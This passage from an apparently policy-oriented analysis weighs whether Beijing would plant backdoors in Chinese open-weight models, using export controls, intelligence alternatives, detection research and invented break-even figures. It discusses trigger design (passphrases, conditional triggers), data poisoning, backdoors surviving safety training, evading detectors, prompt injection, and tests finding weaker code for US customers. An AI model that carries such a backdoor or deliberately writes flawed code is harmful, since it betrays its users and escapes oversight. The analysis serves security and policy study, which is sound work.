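The second conflict is over access. On 7 July 2026, Reuters reported that Chinese authorities had spent the past month meeting technology companies "about potentially restricting overseas access" to the country's most advanced models, as quoted in Trivium China's *Beijing considers limiting access to advanced models* (2026). The Ministry of Commerce led the talks, and Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai took part. Fortune (2026) adds that they discussed both open and closed models, including some unreleased ones, and that leaking or stealing such technology might become a national security offence. CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) reports that the options went as far as barring public release.

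Trivium thinks Beijing wants the kind of influence over dangerous models that Washington already has. In April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model that could find and exploit software flaws on its own, and at first gave only selected American organisations access. Mark Witzke of the University of California San Diego told Shen (2026) that as Chinese open models approach such abilities, China may find them "too dangerous to be released, especially in open form".

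For a while the talks seemed unlikely to lead to anything. Moonshot launched Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, on 16 July, and Xi gave his speech in favour of open source the next day. Moonshot published the full weights on 27 July, one day early. But Webster points out that the second of the "four views" in Xi's speech was about risk and keeping AI "controllable". Four days after the speech, the Financial Times reported that the ministry was consulting AI and chip companies about tighter export controls, according to Trivium China's *China is still mulling model controls* (2026).

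Chinese legal scholars had been working on a compromise, the "tiered governance" that Cheung and Wang see Beijing moving towards. At a roundtable held by the Supreme People's Court's intellectual property court in May, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed a version in which basic open-source technology would need only a filing with a regulator, frontier technology would face a security assessment and export controls, and core technology would stay closed or open only within strict limits. Another scholar, Huang Li, wants to bar developers from publishing any weights that would help someone make biological or chemical weapons or find security holes. None of this had become law by August, but a commentary account run by state television was already explaining the idea to the Chinese public.

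The scholars worry mainly that dangerous or strategically valuable technology will get out, which is a reason to withhold a model rather than sabotage it. Webster focuses on similar risks when he discusses what might trigger a clampdown. He doubts that Beijing fears dissidents using open models, since it already watches its internet closely, but he thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests could lead it to clamp down. There is little discussion of how foreign customers would react.

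Openness has so far done little to weaken Beijing's security. An engineer at Z.ai told Cheung and Wang that publishing weights changes little, because most people lack the computing power to use the largest models in a way that would threaten China, and the United States already has stronger ones. The steady releases until now therefore don't prove that Beijing would put openness first once its labs caught up.

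### The export controls of October 2026

On 16 October, China's commerce and science ministries proposed in *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026) to add 40 technologies to the country's list of banned and restricted exports. Of these, 23 concern AI, including large models, agents and computing clusters. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), 14 of the 40 would be banned and 26 restricted. Global Times presents the change as a routine update that protects national security and keeps core technology from leaving the country.

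The draft's details are milder than the headline number suggests. Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), in *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*, described how the draft would treat different cases. The account belongs to state television and had explained tiered governance in July, so it had an interest in reassuring readers.

| Technology or activity | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| Models trained on China's "core data" | Export banned |
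| Models trained on "important data" | Export needs a licence |
| AI agents above a certain performance | Export needs a licence, and is banned if the technology is mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work |
| New open-source releases of AI technology | Automatic licence |
| Technology already public through open-source release or academic papers | Not covered |
| Foreign use through a website, app or API | Not covered |

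Until a final list takes effect, companies must register before they transfer any of these technologies abroad or license them for use there. They must tell the ministry who will receive the technology, in which country and for what purpose. Public consultation closed on 15 November, and no final list appears to have come out by early December.

Registration has not stopped the labs from publishing. Within a week of the announcement, DeepSeek and another developer, MiniMax, had registered and gone ahead with open releases and overseas licensing, according to Yuyuan Tantian. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) notes that foreigners could already use DeepSeek, so the approval mainly concerned the transfer of the technology. Later in October, however, Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS wrote that the draft signalled a potential shift away from Beijing's long-standing support for open weights.

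Chilukuri's concern is reasonable even if every licence is automatic today. Once labs need the ministry's approval before each release, officials can delay or block one by changing the conditions. According to Yuyuan Tantian, the draft's thresholds include more than 10²⁶ calculations, more than 2 trillion parameters, and abilities among the top ten in the world. Kimi K3 already exceeds the parameter threshold. The exemption for public technology would protect K3, but a successor of the same size could need a licence if exceeding that threshold is enough to require one.

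The draft leaves foreigners free to use Chinese models over the internet, as AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) also reports. Export controls ordinarily distinguish between selling a service and handing over the technology behind it. For a foreign customer, though, this is backwards, because Beijing wants to supervise the downloadable models but not the hosted services, which require far more trust.

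Yuyuan Tantian adds that members of WAICO, Beijing's new AI cooperation organisation, would get easier access to technology for joint projects. That fits the dependence argument better than the credibility argument, because Beijing would be rewarding members with access to its technology.

### Open control and secret betrayal

The Ministry of Commerce led the talks on restricting the labs' foreign customers, even though it defends Chinese companies in trade disputes and might be expected to speak up for those customers. Even the economic side of the Chinese state seems willing to put control ahead of reputation when it believes national security is at stake.

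Beijing did consult the labs first, however. Two lawyers who took part in the discussions told Yuyuan Tantian that the published draft of the export controls reflected many of the companies' concerns, and the generous treatment of open source may be one result. Beijing's willingness to listen suggests that it cares about the labs' business, but the labs would have no such chance to raise concerns about a secret backdoor operation.

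Foreigners can also prepare for a policy they know about. A company that worries about censorship can test for it, one that fears losing access to the next model can keep an American alternative ready, and neither has been deceived. Beijing can lift export limits if they do too much damage, but it could not restore the labs' reputation as easily after someone proved that it had sabotaged their models. Its willingness to censor models and restrict access shows that it does not put reputation abroad first, but many governments that would openly restrict an export would hesitate to sabotage it secretly.

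### What is left to protect

Access limits could still weaken Beijing's restraint, because they leave it with a smaller open-source lead to lose. With the invented figures used earlier, a gain of 10 and a loss of 200, a backdoor breaks even at a 5% chance of exposure and attribution. If Beijing keeps its best models at home, it gives up much of the influence it expected from future releases, whether or not a backdoor is found. Suppose this cuts the loss from exposure to 80. The break-even chance then rises to 12.5%, so backdoors with a 5% to 12.5% chance of exposure and attribution would become worth the risk.

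That assumes the backdoor is still worth 10, which is most plausible for the last strong model that Beijing allows to be released openly. Foreign companies would adopt it for demanding work and keep it for a long time, because no better one would follow. Once only weaker models are open, fewer of them will run in places worth spying on. If the backdoor's value falls to 4, the break-even chance is back at 5%, and if it falls to 2, the chance is 2.5%. Closing the best models makes Beijing less cautious overall only if it reduces what Beijing could lose proportionally more than it reduces what Beijing could steal.

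Developers have built thousands of products on Qwen and DeepSeek models that are already public, and the draft does not try to withdraw them. These older models would stay in use and preserve part of China's open-source lead for a few years. Proof of a backdoor in a new model would cast suspicion on the old ones and their makers, which gives Beijing some reason for restraint even after it has stopped publishing its best work.

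A lab that stopped giving away its best model would probably still want to sell access to it. Foreign customers would then have to trust the lab with everything they typed, so the lab could lose their business too after a scandal over its open models. In that case L might not fall from 200 to 80 at all. But every company that switched from a downloaded model to one hosted in China would be openly sending its text there, so a backdoor would give Beijing less additional information.

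## What a backdoor would add to China's other sources of intelligence

Most of the calculations so far use an invented value of 10 for V, the extra intelligence value of a backdoor. Intelligence services don't publish what their sources are worth, but outsiders can study what a backdoored model might deliver and how much of that China already gets in other ways.

### What a backdoored model could do

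A backdoored model could write weaker software for chosen targets. Banerjee and Aarne's fictional scenario, in which China corrupts an American coding agent, shows why this might appeal to a spy. By 2028 in their story, Chinese intelligence has spent billions looking for unknown flaws in software and slipping backdoors into thousands of programs. Each target takes separate work, and defenders often repair a flaw before anyone can use it. But a handful of coding agents now write nearly all new code at the top American technology companies, so corrupting one agent achieves as much as thousands of separate operations. The corrupted agent inserts flaws rarely enough that they pass for ordinary mistakes.

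A Chinese model would need a similar role in American programming to be as valuable, and Chinese models have begun to gain one. Remler notes that Cursor and Windsurf, two popular American coding tools, have used models from Z.ai, and thinks Chinese models may process millions of fragments of American companies' code every day.

A backdoor could also make a company's AI agent use any of its permissions against the company. Such an agent may hold passwords, read shared folders, run commands and send messages.

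A backdoor could also make a model fail when triggered. Banerjee and Aarne give the example of a military drone that works normally until it detects a particular visual marker and then doesn't attack. A less dramatic example is an analyst's tool that underestimates one country's forces. Such failures would be sabotage rather than spying, since they would give Beijing no information.

Agents are more valuable to a spy than chatbots because they gather their own material and act on it, often without anyone reading each step. A chatbot sees only what somebody types or pastes into it, and its answer has no effect until a person acts on it. In *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, testimony to a commission that advises the US Congress on China, Lohn (2026) adds that companies are now writing down for their agents what only their employees used to know. A thief who steals the blueprints of a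 machine for making advanced chips still lacks the engineers' decades of experience in keeping it running, but can steal that experience too once the company has written it down for its agents.

But Lohn is describing theft in general, and a hacker could copy those files without a backdoor. Agents make companies more valuable targets for every kind of spy, so they raise V only where a backdoor reaches something that a hacker could not.

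### How much of it would reach Beijing

The best-known reason to doubt that a backdoor would yield much is Kyle Miller's point that user data cannot flow back to Beijing from a model on the user's own computers. Pierre Baque, whose company Neural Concept makes AI design software for carmakers and chipmakers, made the same point in the article republished by KrASIA: "The Chinese cannot spy on you through a model that you host." This is about right if a company controls what its agents can connect to, but too strong if an agent has an open internet connection.

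Remler replies in the report that local deployment "does not contain these risks". In *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, a later Just Security article, Remler concedes that no data flows to China from a self-hosted model and that Beijing cannot manipulate it remotely, but does not consider this enough protection. The model may still write insecure code, and it may be easy to hijack through prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. In tests Remler cites, almost 77% of such attempts succeeded against DeepSeek's R1, compared with 27% against OpenAI's o1-preview.

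Miller and Remler are both right, because Miller's argument concerns information going to China and Remler's concerns harm that the model does where it runs. Insecure code does not itself send data to China. Somebody there would still have to find the product that contains it, reach that product over a network, break in and get the data out. A backdoor in a coding model therefore makes a hacking operation easier but does not replace it. The weakness to prompt injection is even less valuable to an intelligence service, because criminals and rival services can exploit it too.

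Whoever plants a backdoor also has little control over who installs the model. A lab can count downloads, but it usually can't tell which ones went to a defence contractor. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 is a partial exception. According to Just Security, any company that sells access to models and has annual revenue above $20 million must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. Moonshot would learn the names of some large hosts this way, but not necessarily their customers' names.

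After installing a model, many users retrain it on their own data, which may weaken a backdoor or leave it intact. Corso doubts that current models reliably retain conditional triggers, but Banerjee and Aarne cite an Anthropic experiment in which planted behaviour survived safety training. Whoever planted the backdoor couldn't test each customer's version, so they wouldn't know where it still worked. Even a success might go unnoticed, since nobody in Beijing would hear about it if a model on an isolated network gave an analyst bad advice.

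These losses multiply. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 40 organisations worth spying on install a backdoored model, and that breaking into each one is worth 5 units to Beijing. The backdoor survives retraining in half of them, which leaves 20. In a quarter of those, the model is doing work that lets the backdoor cause a useful flaw, which leaves 5. Chinese hackers find and exploit the flaw in 40% of those, which leaves 2, so the backdoor brings in material worth 10 units. If hackers would have got into one of the two without it, V is only 5, and with a loss of 200 the break-even chance of exposure and attribution falls from 5% to 2.5%. Any realistic estimate would have to allow for each of these steps.

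### What hackers already get

Lohn lists several other ways China gets intelligence, including bulk purchases from data vendors, sensors on Chinese vehicles and drones, data that crosses Chinese telecommunications networks, recruitment of foreign experts, and hacking. Hacking alone has given China much of what it might want from a backdoor.

Salt Typhoon, a hacking group that American officials link to the Chinese government, broke into hundreds of companies, including AT&T and Verizon, to collect phone records and intelligence on senior US officials, according to SC Media's *T-Mobile cybersecurity staff cut cable to expel Chinese hackers* (2026). Defense One (2025) reports that the group targeted some 80 countries and that the FBI told at least 600 organisations that the hackers were interested in their systems. The group also targeted Donald Trump's phone conversations. DomainTools' *Inside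 Salt Typhoon* adds that the hackers collected data from the systems that phone companies use for court-ordered wiretaps.

A coding model probably could not have done better at this. The hackers also did not face strong defences everywhere. *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, 2026) reports that the US government was warned four years earlier that weak security in the country's phone networks had created a "perilous" situation.

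The hacking by Volt Typhoon, another Chinese state group, is closer to how a backdoor would be used in wartime. *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*, a February 2024 advisory from the American cybersecurity agency CISA, the NSA and the FBI, reports that the group broke into communications, energy, transport and water organisations, including some on the Pacific island of Guam. It had kept its access to some of them for at least five years. The agencies concluded that the hackers were preparing to disrupt services in a crisis or war, rather than carrying out normal espionage. In one case, the hackers had already reached a control system and could have moved to a second.

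Researchers have since found that the group also steals information. In October 2026 Black Lotus Labs, the research arm of the American network company Lumen, described how Volt Typhoon hides its attacks by routing each one through a new chain of hijacked devices. *Silent Train* (Zetter, 2026) reports that the researchers have notified hundreds of victims over three years, including defence contractors, satellite operators and universities that do military research. Many are in Hawaii, California and Texas, which support American operations in the Pacific. The lead researcher, Mike Horka, had seen the hackers take documents about military operations and thought they were combining espionage with preparations for war.

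Exposure has not stopped Volt Typhoon. Microsoft and the Five Eyes intelligence alliance publicly identified the group in May 2023 (Bamber and Shelley, 2026, *Major Cyber Incident*), and the FBI disrupted a network of hijacked routers it used in early 2024. The group then relied more on its new method, which lets it assemble a replacement chain in under two minutes, according to *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon’s covert, ephemeral network* (Kapko, 2026). Sources cited in *China’s ‘Volt Typhoon’ quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown* (DiMolfetta, 2026) say that Energy Department facilities were also affected.

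A hacking group can survive exposure partly because it has no customers to lose. The Washington Times (2026) reports that in April 2026, American and allied agencies described a network of hijacked home devices and named Integrity Technology Group, a Chinese contractor, as its controller. DomainTools says that Salt Typhoon also used contractors' infrastructure, which makes its operations easier to deny. Few foreign programmers have heard of these firms, let alone built products on their technology.

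Better-known companies are sometimes implicated too. In August 2026 a House investigation found that three Chinese state-owned telecoms companies had kept equipment and data-centre space in the United States after regulators tried to push them out. One of their networks appeared in routes to Salt Typhoon's servers (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds*). Chinese experts answered that the claims had no factual basis and reflected a misunderstanding of how global communications work (Chen, 2026, *US Congress ‘Salt Typhoon’ report politicizes cybersecurity, lacks technical evidence*). But these companies had already lost most of their American business, so the accusation harmed Beijing much less than a similar one against Alibaba's Qwen team would.

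### Hosted services, software flaws and insiders

Many people send their data to China without being hacked. Fedasiuk points out that a single request to DeepSeek's own service for its V3 model can contain up to 100,000 words, including earlier conversation and background documents. A start-up that uses the service to help write software sends part of its code with each request. The security company Feroot found that the code of DeepSeek's login page links to the infrastructure of China Mobile, which the Pentagon lists as a Chinese military company, according to Remler. This is a possible route for data to reach the Chinese state, but it does not show that an intelligence officer has read any.

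A hosted service would also be a better place for a backdoor than published weights. Remler notes that customers have no technical way to check which model is answering, or whether the company has altered the answers on its servers. Chinese intelligence could therefore have the company give bad code to one customer for a week and then stop. The customer might keep a few suspicious answers but would not have the altered model. Publishing weights with a backdoor would give every user a permanent copy of the evidence. But the most interesting targets are also the least likely to send their work to a server in China, and many self-host to avoid doing so.

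Since 2021, the *Provisions on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities* have also required Chinese companies to report software flaws to the government before disclosing them publicly. Remler concludes that Chinese intelligence learns of these flaws early. In late 2021, an engineer at Alibaba's cloud subsidiary, the maker of Qwen, found a severe flaw in Log4j, free software used worldwide, and told the American foundation that maintains it. Chinese media reported that the industry ministry then suspended a cybersecurity partnership with the subsidiary for six months because it had not told the ministry promptly.

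Log4j was not a Chinese product, so the case shows that these reports can cover foreign software too. Any flaw that a Chinese researcher finds in such software could give the state a way into the organisations that use it. An early report is useful only until someone fixes the flaw, but there is no sabotage to discover, because nobody planted the flaw. An intelligence agency that receives enough of these reports has less need for a model that writes new flaws into code.

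Recruited insiders offer more precision. An insider can choose which documents to take, explain what they mean, and carry them out of a building whose computers have no internet connection. But the people involved risk prison. In 2022 an American court sentenced Xu Yanjun, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, to 20 years for plotting to steal aviation technology. He had tried to get jet-engine secrets from a GE Aviation engineer who by then was cooperating with the FBI.

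The table compares these sources. Its entries are rough judgements based on the cases above.

| Source | Reach | Control over targets | Cost to Beijing if exposed | Does a champion lab bear the blame? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored open-weight model | Anyone who runs it, even on an isolated network | Weak, because users select themselves and may retrain it | High, because the open-source lead suffers | Yes |
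| Network intrusion | Hundreds of organisations in dozens of countries | Strong | Moderate, and known groups carry on | No, mainly hackers and contractors |
| Chinese-hosted AI service | Only people who send data to China | Weak over who signs up, strong over what each user gets | High for the service, though many users already suspect it | Yes |
| Reported software flaws | Any product in which Chinese companies find flaws | Strong until somebody repairs the flaw | Low, since the rules are public | Usually not |
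| Recruited insider | One organisation at a time | Very strong | Arrests and a diplomatic dispute | No |

A backdoor is the only source in the table that would give China little control, do it serious harm if discovered, and bring blame on one of its champion labs. For ordinary peacetime spying it looks like a poor choice, because Chinese intelligence can already pick its targets, break into many of them and carry on after being caught, without damaging the reputation of Qwen or DeepSeek.

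### What the alternatives cannot supply

The case for a high V rests on jobs that hackers and insiders do badly. The clearest example is attacking isolated networks. A hacker in China cannot reach a computer with no outside connection, but the computer's owner may copy a downloaded model onto it, and a backdoor in that model could then corrupt the owner's work. The backdoor could not easily send anything out, so its main use there would be sabotage, unless flawed software written on the isolated network was later used somewhere hackers could reach.

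The value of this depends on who runs Chinese models on such networks. The Chinese army has a project that does so, but American and allied militaries have little reason to do the same when they can use American models. Public bodies and companies in other countries are more plausible victims. Some would interest Chinese intelligence, though fewer than one might guess from the download figures.

**Long-lasting presence** is a weaker argument for a backdoor than it first appears, because Volt Typhoon has kept access for five years, while many users replace their models within months. But flawed code written by a backdoored model can stay in use after the model is replaced, and the flaw needs no upkeep. Volt Typhoon's hackers have to keep returning to steal new passwords, and each visit gives defenders another chance to notice them. Defenders can also throw out intruders more easily than they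 can remove a forgotten flaw from thousands of products. SC Media recounts that in 2024 T-Mobile's security chief and three colleagues ended an intrusion by cutting a cable in a data centre.

In a **war**, the owners of power stations and military networks might disconnect them from the internet. That would shut out many hackers, but a backdoored model already inside could still fail when triggered, as long as the trigger did not depend on a message from China. This may be the only advantage of a backdoor that nothing else in the table can match at scale. It would matter only if the disconnected systems relied on a Chinese model for something important. Volt Typhoon targeted water and power systems directly, and an attack on those would probably cause more disruption than a faulty coding assistant.

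In the earlier example, hackers' existing access reduced V from 10 to 5. If sabotage that only the backdoor could achieve were worth another 5 to Beijing at the time of planting, V would be 10 again. Half of that value would then come from peacetime spying and half from preparing for war, and a planner who thought war unlikely would have little reason to count the second half.

### Whether states would invest in it

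In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne doubt that states would now spend heavily on sabotage (attacks that make a model perform worse), partly because the United States and China are not in an urgent race to build human-level AI. The precedents they cite had more obviously strategic targets: Stuxnet damaged Iran's nuclear programme, and Triton attacked industrial control systems.

They treat subversion, in which the model itself works for the attacker, as a separate danger. A backdoor that makes a model write insecure code is a form of subversion, and they think such backdoors are already technically feasible. Their scepticism about sabotage therefore applies more directly to a backdoor meant only to make a system fail, and it is not evidence that China wouldn't plant one for spying.

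Banerjee and Aarne also point out that states have limited resources and don't like to waste their best tools on minor targets. The same logic applies to a champion lab's credibility, which Beijing might be able to exploit only once.

V could change quickly as AI changes China's other ways of gathering intelligence. Lohn describes a Chinese attacker who combined about twenty AI models to carry out attacks with ordinary hacking tools, and warns that AI is finding software flaws faster than companies can repair them. If that continues, hacking will get easier and a backdoor will add less. But most major intrusions so far have exploited simple lapses, such as default passwords and unencrypted data, which AI could help defenders fix. Lohn thinks it is not yet clear whether attackers or defenders will benefit more. If defenders do, China could lose many of its easiest sources, and a model that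 its targets install themselves would become a more attractive way in.

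## How likely a backdoor is to be found and blamed on the state

Beijing's open-source lead gives it a reason not to plant a backdoor only if it fears that someone would find the backdoor and convince the world that the Chinese state was responsible. In the running example, where a backdoor is worth 10 and the loss is 200, the chance of both happening has to exceed 5% to deter it. Nobody can measure that chance, but research from 2025 and 2026 gives a fair idea of which backdoors outsiders would find.

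### What current methods can find

Banerjee and Aarne list four defences against tampering: securing the computers a lab uses to train its models, checking the training data, examining the finished model, and monitoring it in use. They consider all four significantly underdeveloped. Someone who downloads a Chinese model can use only the last two, because the lab controls the computers and withholds the data.

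The simplest way to examine a finished model is to give it many prompts and look at its responses. This works well for anything the model does often, which is why Banerjee and Aarne worry least about political bias, but it can easily miss rare behaviour. Cohere saw suspicious network calls from Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next in fewer than one call in 100,000. At exactly that rate, a tester who made 1,000 calls would have about a 1% chance of seeing one and need roughly 300,000 calls for a 95% chance.

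Those figures assume that the behaviour appears at random. If it depends on a trigger, a million calls without the trigger won't reveal it. Banerjee and Aarne describe two such designs. In one, the trigger is a passphrase, such as a random string, that Chinese agents inside a target company slip into its files. Even a string of ten lower-case letters has about 141 trillion possible values, too many for anyone to try them all. The other design needs two conditions at once, such as signs of American code and the name of a particular company, so routine testing is unlikely to meet both.

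An auditor could in principle find a backdoor without guessing its trigger by examining the model's weights, where the link between trigger and response must be stored. This is difficult because a large model stores a vast number of associations, and the auditor has no list of the harmless ones to compare them with. Researchers have built detectors that catch some planted behaviour, but attackers who know how a detector works can design backdoors that evade it.

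A clean test result therefore shows that a model behaved well under the conditions the testers tried. It is good evidence against a crude backdoor but weak evidence against one whose designer expected the test.

### How reliable a trigger can be

Jason Corso, a University of Michigan professor, doubts that current models retain conditional triggers reliably. If he is right, a backdoor planted by Chinese engineers might often fail to activate and so yield little intelligence, or it might activate on the wrong prompts and attract attention.

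Research only partly supports this doubt. Planting a backdoor appears to be easy. Banerjee and Aarne cite experiments by Anthropic researchers in which 250 malicious documents were enough to backdoor models ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They also cite a study of 24 models in which larger models picked up malicious behaviour from small amounts of poisoned data faster than smaller ones did. Moonshot's Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, is far larger than any model in the Anthropic experiments, but neither result suggests that size offers protection. A lab that controls its own training could also use as many poisoned examples as it liked.

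Keeping the behaviour confined to the right trigger is harder. In experiments on lightly retrained coding models, the harmful code appeared 268 times as often with the right trigger as with a wrong one when the trigger was based on meaning, but only 1.25 times as often when it was a feature of the code's structure. With structural triggers, the models also misfired on structures that were not in their training data.

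Corso's doubt is well founded for some triggers but probably not for others, and a foreign ministry's name looks more like the kind that works. If a trigger is unreliable, Beijing has two reasons not to plant the backdoor, because misfires make exposure more likely and failures make the backdoor less useful.

### Four tests of Chinese models

Two of the best-known tests of Chinese models found nothing hidden: the Swedish Defence Research Agency's study of DeepSeek and Cognition's tests of its Kimi-based coding model, SWE-1.7, both described in Thorbecke's Taipei Times column. Two others found weaker code for American customers: Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* (2026), which compares four Chinese models with an American one, and a study of Qwen3-Coder by the security company Hirundo, which Luria describes. Booz Allen, Hirundo and Cognition all followed up CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws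 in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers*.

| Tester | Chinese models or products tested | American comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish Defence Research Agency | DeepSeek models, for use in public administration | None mentioned by Thorbecke | No technical backdoor |
| Cognition | SWE-1.7 and newer Chinese models | Leading American models | No statistically meaningful effect from trigger words |
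| Booz Allen | Qwen3-Coder, DeepSeek V4-Pro, MiniMax M2.5, Kimi K2.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | More flaws for a US agency in three of the four Chinese models, fewer in Claude |
| Hirundo | Qwen3-Coder | None | 70% of applications hackable for a US defence contractor, 59% for a Chinese one |

**The Swedish agency** found no misleading functions either, apart from "boilerplate responses" on Chinese foreign policy and party matters. Thorbecke doesn't give the number of tests or list the triggers, so it is hard to say how well hidden a backdoor would have had to be to escape detection.

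After retraining Kimi, Cognition evaluated its version on propaganda and censorship, and on security. The model performed in line with leading American ones. That is what Cognition's customers need to know, but it is weaker evidence about the model Moonshot released, because the retraining could have weakened a fault that was there before. Cognition also had a product to sell, and a bad result would have cost it money.

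Booz Allen, an American defence contractor, says it ran more than 2,800 trials in May 2026. The models wrote new programs, added features to existing ones and looked for ten flaws that the testers had planted. To isolate the customer's effect, the testers kept the task the same and changed one phrase in the instructions, according to Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code? (Technical Appendix)*. The phrase named a US federal agency, for instance, or a Uyghur human rights group. Neutral versions named a football fan club or a local restaurant.

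When the customer was a US federal agency, Qwen3-Coder's vulnerability score rose by 130%. DeepSeek's and MiniMax's scores rose much less, one by 20% and the other by 5%. Kimi's did not change, and Claude's fell by 18%. The effect was therefore absent in the only American model tested, but also in one of the Chinese models. Kimi's result is consistent with that of Cognition, which built on a later version of Kimi. Much of the apparent contradiction between Booz Allen's and Cognition's findings could come from differences between Qwen and Kimi.

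The sample was smaller than it looks from the headline number. The appendix gives a total of 3,389 runs, but Booz Allen could score only 1,016 of them for vulnerabilities because the models refused so often. Spread evenly over five models and 27 wordings, that would be fewer than eight scored programs per combination, though Booz Allen repeated its key tests up to 15 times. With so few programs, a 5% rise could easily be noise, but a 130% rise is much harder to dismiss. Booz Allen also has an interest in the result, because it sells AI security testing and wants Washington to ban these models from government work.

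**Hirundo** ran a narrower test. It asked Qwen3-Coder for the same web service 190 times for each named customer, then ran ready-made attacks against the finished applications. The test was stricter in one way, because it counted an application as hackable only if an attack succeeded. The widely quoted 19% is the relative difference between 70% and 59% of applications being hackable. With 190 applications per customer, the margin of error on that 11-point gap is almost ten points, so the true gap might be anywhere from one or two points to about twenty.

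*Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026), an independent review of the study, gives more reasons for caution. Hirundo chose its task because it had shown the clearest gap among 11 tasks in a small trial, which tends to make an effect look larger than it is. The American contractor and the Hong Kong democracy group were deliberate edge cases. The reviewers had found no third-party replication by 1 November. Hirundo also tested no American model, so its study cannot show whether the problem is specific to Chinese models. CrowdStrike wrote that biases of this kind could affect any language model. A fair comparison would have American models write code for customers the US government dislikes.

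Hirundo's numbers also show how easily a deliberate flaw could go unnoticed. A tester needs about 290 applications for each customer to reliably detect a rise from 59% to 70% in the share open to attack. If someone kept the rise to two points, the tester would need about 9,400, and would still have to guess which customer to name. But the smaller rise would also be less useful to the spies, because it would open only two more applications in every hundred to attack.

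### Intent and side effects

None of these tests can distinguish a planted flaw from a side effect of training. Booz Allen writes that it has no proof of intent and saw no model insert a backdoor into code. Hirundo concedes in an appendix that its study cannot show whether anyone put the gap there on purpose.

Some details suggest that the flawed code was a side effect of training rather than a deliberate backdoor. When Booz Allen asked MiniMax M2.5 for air-defence code, the model's visible reasoning included a rule against helping with military systems and arguments for and against refusing, but it then wrote the program. The code had more bugs than usual and called on six software packages that did not exist. The rule does not mention China or America. A model trained both to refuse such requests and to be helpful may write worse code when the two conflict.

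The disappearance of Qwen3-Coder's gaps after Hirundo removed the model's political alignment is weaker evidence that they were a side effect than it seems. Training that removes a model's hostility to a Hong Kong democracy group might also erase a deliberate link between that group and insecure code. The retrained model still wrote measurably weaker code for the American contractor than for a neutral customer, so part of the effect may come from the words "defence contractor" and be unrelated to Beijing.

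General sloppiness helps criminals and rival intelligence services as much as it helps China's. Better evidence of intent would be a flaw that took the same unusual form every time and that only someone who knew about it in advance could exploit. Neither company reports such a flaw.

### From discovery to blame

Even if investigators showed that a backdoor was deliberate, they would still have to determine who planted it. If it were in the file that Alibaba itself published, they could rule out someone who altered a copy afterwards. The remaining suspects would be the lab, a rogue or recruited employee, and an outsider who had poisoned the public text the model trained on.

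That last possibility has already happened. In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put malicious text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train R1. According to Banerjee and Aarne, this planted a weakness that let users get around the model's safety rules. It counts as a backdoor in a major Chinese model, so the common claim that nobody has documented one is true only of backdoors planted by the developer or the state. Any lab that blames a third party for a backdoor can also cite this case as a precedent.

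Forensic tools can trace malicious code back to the training examples that taught the model to write it, but they need the training data. An innocent lab could therefore help clear its name by opening its records to investigators it trusted. A guilty lab would refuse, but an innocent lab might also refuse because of trade secrets or copyright problems.

The most convincing evidence would probably come from outside the model. Investigators might catch a hacking group already linked to Beijing exploiting the flaw the backdoor produces. An engineer might defect, or a Western intelligence agency might publish an intercepted order. Beijing could reduce these risks by using the backdoor rarely, but it would then learn less.

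Foreigners could blame the state without proof, however. A trigger naming a Taiwanese ministry would be enough to convince many of them that Beijing was responsible, especially given China's intelligence law. Beijing could also be wrongly blamed for a backdoor that a criminal had planted in Qwen, and would then suffer the loss without having gained anything. Because it faces some of that risk however well it behaves, only the extra risk from planting its own backdoor should deter it.

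A trigger that is harder to find is also easier to attribute once found. Outsiders will probably never find a random passphrase, but if they do, nobody will believe that the model learned it by accident. A broad trigger such as "US defence contractor" is easy to find, but also easy to explain away as an accident of training. If the passphrase has a 4% chance of exposure and a 90% chance of attribution once exposed, and the broad trigger has a 60% chance of exposure and a 6% chance of attribution, the chance of being both found and blamed on the state is 3.6% in each case, below the 5% break-even.

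Deniability looks less attractive if exposure does harm even without attribution. If exposure without attribution causes a loss of 40, as in the first section's example, the passphrase is still worth using, with an expected loss of about 7, but the broad trigger is not, with an expected loss of about 30. A careful planner would then choose the passphrase and rely on nobody finding it.

### Weights that nobody can recall

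A spy agency can delete its tools from a hacked server when it finishes, but a lab cannot recall its published weights, so a backdoor in them would have to stay secret for a long time. Once somebody finds the trigger, any lab can repeat the test and get the same result.

The earlier example had a 2% chance of discovery each year, or 9.6% over five years. The table compares this with other invented rates, using the 5% break-even.

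| Yearly chance of discovery | Chance over five years | If blame is certain | If blame follows half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.9% | 4.9%, just pays | 2.5%, pays |
| 2% | 9.6% | 9.6%, does not pay | 4.8%, just pays |
| 3% | 14.1% | 14.1%, does not pay | 7.1%, does not pay |
| 1% at first, doubling every year | 28.0% | 28.0%, does not pay | 14.0%, does not pay |

If the chance of discovery is 2% a year, sabotage is not worthwhile when the world is certain to blame Beijing, but it is marginally worthwhile when the chance of blame is 50%. The last row is more worrying for a planner because the yearly chance of discovery may not stay constant. In that row, it rises from a level that looks safe to one far above the break-even point, and the planner cannot know in advance how quickly detectors will improve.

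Permanence deters less than the table implies, because Beijing would get most of the intelligence early and suffer the loss late. If it counts each year 10% less than the one before, the 9.6% risk is equivalent to an immediate risk of 7.9%. That is still too high if blame is certain, but the 4.8% falls to about 4%. The officials who approve the operation may also have moved on by the time anyone finds the backdoor, so they would probably discount the later years more heavily than the state should.

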